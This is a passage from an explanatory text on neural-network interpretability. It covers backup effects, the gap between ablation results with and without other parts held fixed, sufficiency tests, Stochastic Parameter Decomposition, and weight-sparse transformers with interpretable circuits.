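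Backup, as in the cat example, causes the opposite error. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the individual effects in only 7 of 5,000 measurements on triples. This is good evidence against backup within the groups tested, but nearly all the other combinations in the model remain unexamined.

### Explaining networks by removing parts

Many researchers try to explain a network by ablation, which means switching off a part and seeing which behaviour changes. The result includes the rest of the network's reaction, so it can differ greatly from what the part normally contributes. Researchers can separate the part's contribution from that reaction by measuring the effect twice, once with the other parts free to react and once with them held at their normal outputs. The Pythia-410M heads had an effect of −0.07 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so someone who reported only the first would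 conclude that the heads were irrelevant.

A complementary test keeps the parts included in an explanation and switches off everything else. If the behaviour persists, those parts are sufficient to produce it. But redundancy means that several different sets of parts can pass. In the network with two identical cat units, an explanation that includes only the first unit passes, and so does one that includes only the second, although neither describes the whole mechanism.

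One response is to divide the network differently. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which can involve many weights. For every input, the method estimates how far it can turn down each piece. It then turns down many pieces at once, by random amounts within those limits, and trains the estimates so that the output stays the same. This guards against marking both units in the cat example as unnecessary for the same picture, because turning both down would change the answer. The method also suits the finding that a network's sensitive directions can combine many weights. Its first demonstrations used very small models, where the experimenters already knew what the right decomposition should look like.

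Another response is to train networks with fewer connections to explain. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues kept most of the weights in small language models at zero throughout training. They then pruned each model to find the parts it needed for a particular task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. The remaining circuits were often small enough for a person to follow connection by connection. For a model of a given size, more zeros made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. They also found it hard to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and had only preliminary results on using the method to explain an existing dense model.
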